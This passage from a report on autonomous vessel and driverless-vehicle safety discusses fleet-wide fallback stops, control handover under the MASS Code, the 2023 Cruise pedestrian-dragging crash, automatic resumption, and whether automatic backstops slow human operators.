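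If a faulty software update makes all three ships misjudge distances, pressing the button once is faster than intervening on each ship separately. But the same fault may also affect how the ships carry out the stop, because ships that misjudge distances can't reliably choose a clear place to wait.

The study's summary also lists a measure that automatically puts the other ships into a minimum risk condition when one ship has a critical event. The detailed table is more cautious and presents this as something for designers to consider when operators are busy controlling one ship by hand, for example if another ship would otherwise sail unsupervised through dense traffic. The cautious version is better because stopping ships A and C whenever ship B has an emergency would create two more problems, and both ships would send alerts that they had entered a fallback state while the operator was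 still working on ship B.

The danger grows with the size of the fleet. Three cargo ships on a 50-mile crossing will probably stop far apart, but hundreds of taxis that stop together can block every route through a district, including the routes their recovery crews need. A fleet command should therefore send each vehicle to a different suitable place before it stops. Only a fault that makes any further movement dangerous justifies stopping every vehicle where it is.

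A command that can stop a fleet is also attractive to an attacker. Under the MASS Code, if someone compromises the security of a control centre, a separate mechanism should isolate it and shut down its communications and control. The ship should then enter a fallback state until it has a secure link to a secure centre, unless someone can take control from another location. This protects ships from false commands, but an intruder who can make the centre appear compromised can stop the fleet without controlling a ship. Companies should include this case when they assess how safe a simultaneous stop would be.

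### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, an automatic safety manoeuvre worsened a crash in San Francisco. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over after a minor side impact is usually sensible because it clears the lane, but here it was dangerous because of where the pedestrian was. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that her feet and lower legs had been visible to one of the car's cameras throughout, but the software did not track them as belonging to a person. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise's corrected software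 was meant to keep the car stationary after a crash of this kind.

Under the formula for the operator's window, the car had time to ask a person, because once it had stopped, the remaining hazard was a blocked lane, which grows worse over minutes. Yet it started moving again within seconds. A remote operator with the right camera view might have seen the woman. More generally, a vehicle that has just hit something should treat moving again as a new decision, and stay where it is unless it has evidence that the space around and beneath it is clear or that staying put is more dangerous, as in a fire.

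Regulation 157 has a related requirement that the systems it covers respond to any collision a competent and careful driver would recognise, for example by stopping, if national traffic rules call for a response. The standard is useful because it is based on what a person would have noticed. A driver who had seen a pedestrian vanish in front of the bonnet would have had a strong reason not to drive on.

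The crash shows that tests of a fallback state should include cases in which the software has misjudged the reason for entering it. It is a single case, so it doesn't show that automatic pull-overs cause more harm than they prevent. Nobody counts the ordinary stops at which pulling over avoided a rear-end collision.

### Taking control again

After a fallback, a person or the system has to decide that normal operation can resume. Øie and colleagues expect that some ships will be able to make this decision themselves when the weather improves or propulsion returns. Letting vehicles resume by themselves saves work for the people supervising them. Nearly all the Waymos that stopped during the San Francisco power cut later drove on by themselves. If they had needed permission each time, agents would have had over 1,500 more requests on the worst evening of the year.

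Whether a stopped vehicle should resume on its own depends on why it stopped. A ship that stopped because it lost its link for two minutes could resume after checking that the link is stable and its planned route is still clear. A ship that has had a fire or a collision should wait for a person, as should any vehicle that may have people close to it, such as a tug crew attaching a line.

When a person does take over, the MASS Code sets conditions for the transfer. Two locations must not be able to control the ship at the same time, the ship and the centre should both show clearly who has control, and the ship must stay under control during the change. The override for the navigation system should be simple, work independently of that system and take effect immediately. Independence and immediate effect matter most after a failure, because an override that runs through the failed software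 may fail with it.

An operator who can take control immediately still needs to understand the situation. Before accepting the ship, the operator should see why it entered the fallback state, what it has done since, which functions still don't work and what it will do next if the operator doesn't intervene. The ship should also discard any commands that were waiting when the link failed, because a waypoint that was safe 20 minutes ago may now lead it into another vessel.

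Recovering a fleet takes longer than stopping it. If one operator needs ten minutes to review each ship, the third ship waits 20 minutes before its review starts, so a fallback state that it can sustain for only 15 minutes is too short. The centre should begin with the ship in the worst position.

### Whether a backstop makes people slower

An operator who knows that the ship will manoeuvre to safety automatically has less reason to hurry. The evidence that operators do respond more slowly is indirect. Pilots in the drone simulation checked their gauges less when they had a perfectly reliable alert, and Lyons and colleagues feared that trust would make fighter pilots less careful. Neither study measured how quickly people respond to an alarm when an automatic manoeuvre will follow. A supervisor who has seen several awkward automatic stops might respond faster to avoid another.

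A rough calculation shows how large the effect would have to be to cancel the benefit. Let *m*₁ be the share of dangerous situations that operators fail to handle without a backstop, *m*₂ the share with one, and *f* the share of those cases in which the backstop also fails. The backstop reduces the number of unhandled dangers as long as

*m*₂ × *f* < *m*₁

If operators miss 5% of dangers without a backstop, adding one that fails 10% of the time would leave more dangers unhandled only if operators began to miss more than 50%. Even if their misses rose to 20%, only 2% of dangers would go unhandled.

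This calculation is too optimistic for two reasons. It treats a successful stop as harmless, but if misses rose from 5% to 20%, many more ships would also stop in awkward places. And *f* may be much higher in the cases that operators miss, because a single misclassification can spoil both the alert and the automatic manoeuvre.

A centre can measure how a backstop affects its operators. In a simulator, it could give one group a backstop and another none, then compare how long they take to respond and how often they miss the deadline. In service, it should record each automatic manoeuvre that followed an unanswered alert as an incident to review, even if it ended well. The MASS Code calls for companies to store operational data for at least 30 days, which is enough for a monthly check but too short to reveal a gradual slowdown over a year. The centre should therefore keep response times for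 longer, along with each operator's workload at the time, so that a manager can tell whether operators have come to rely on the backstop or have too many ships.
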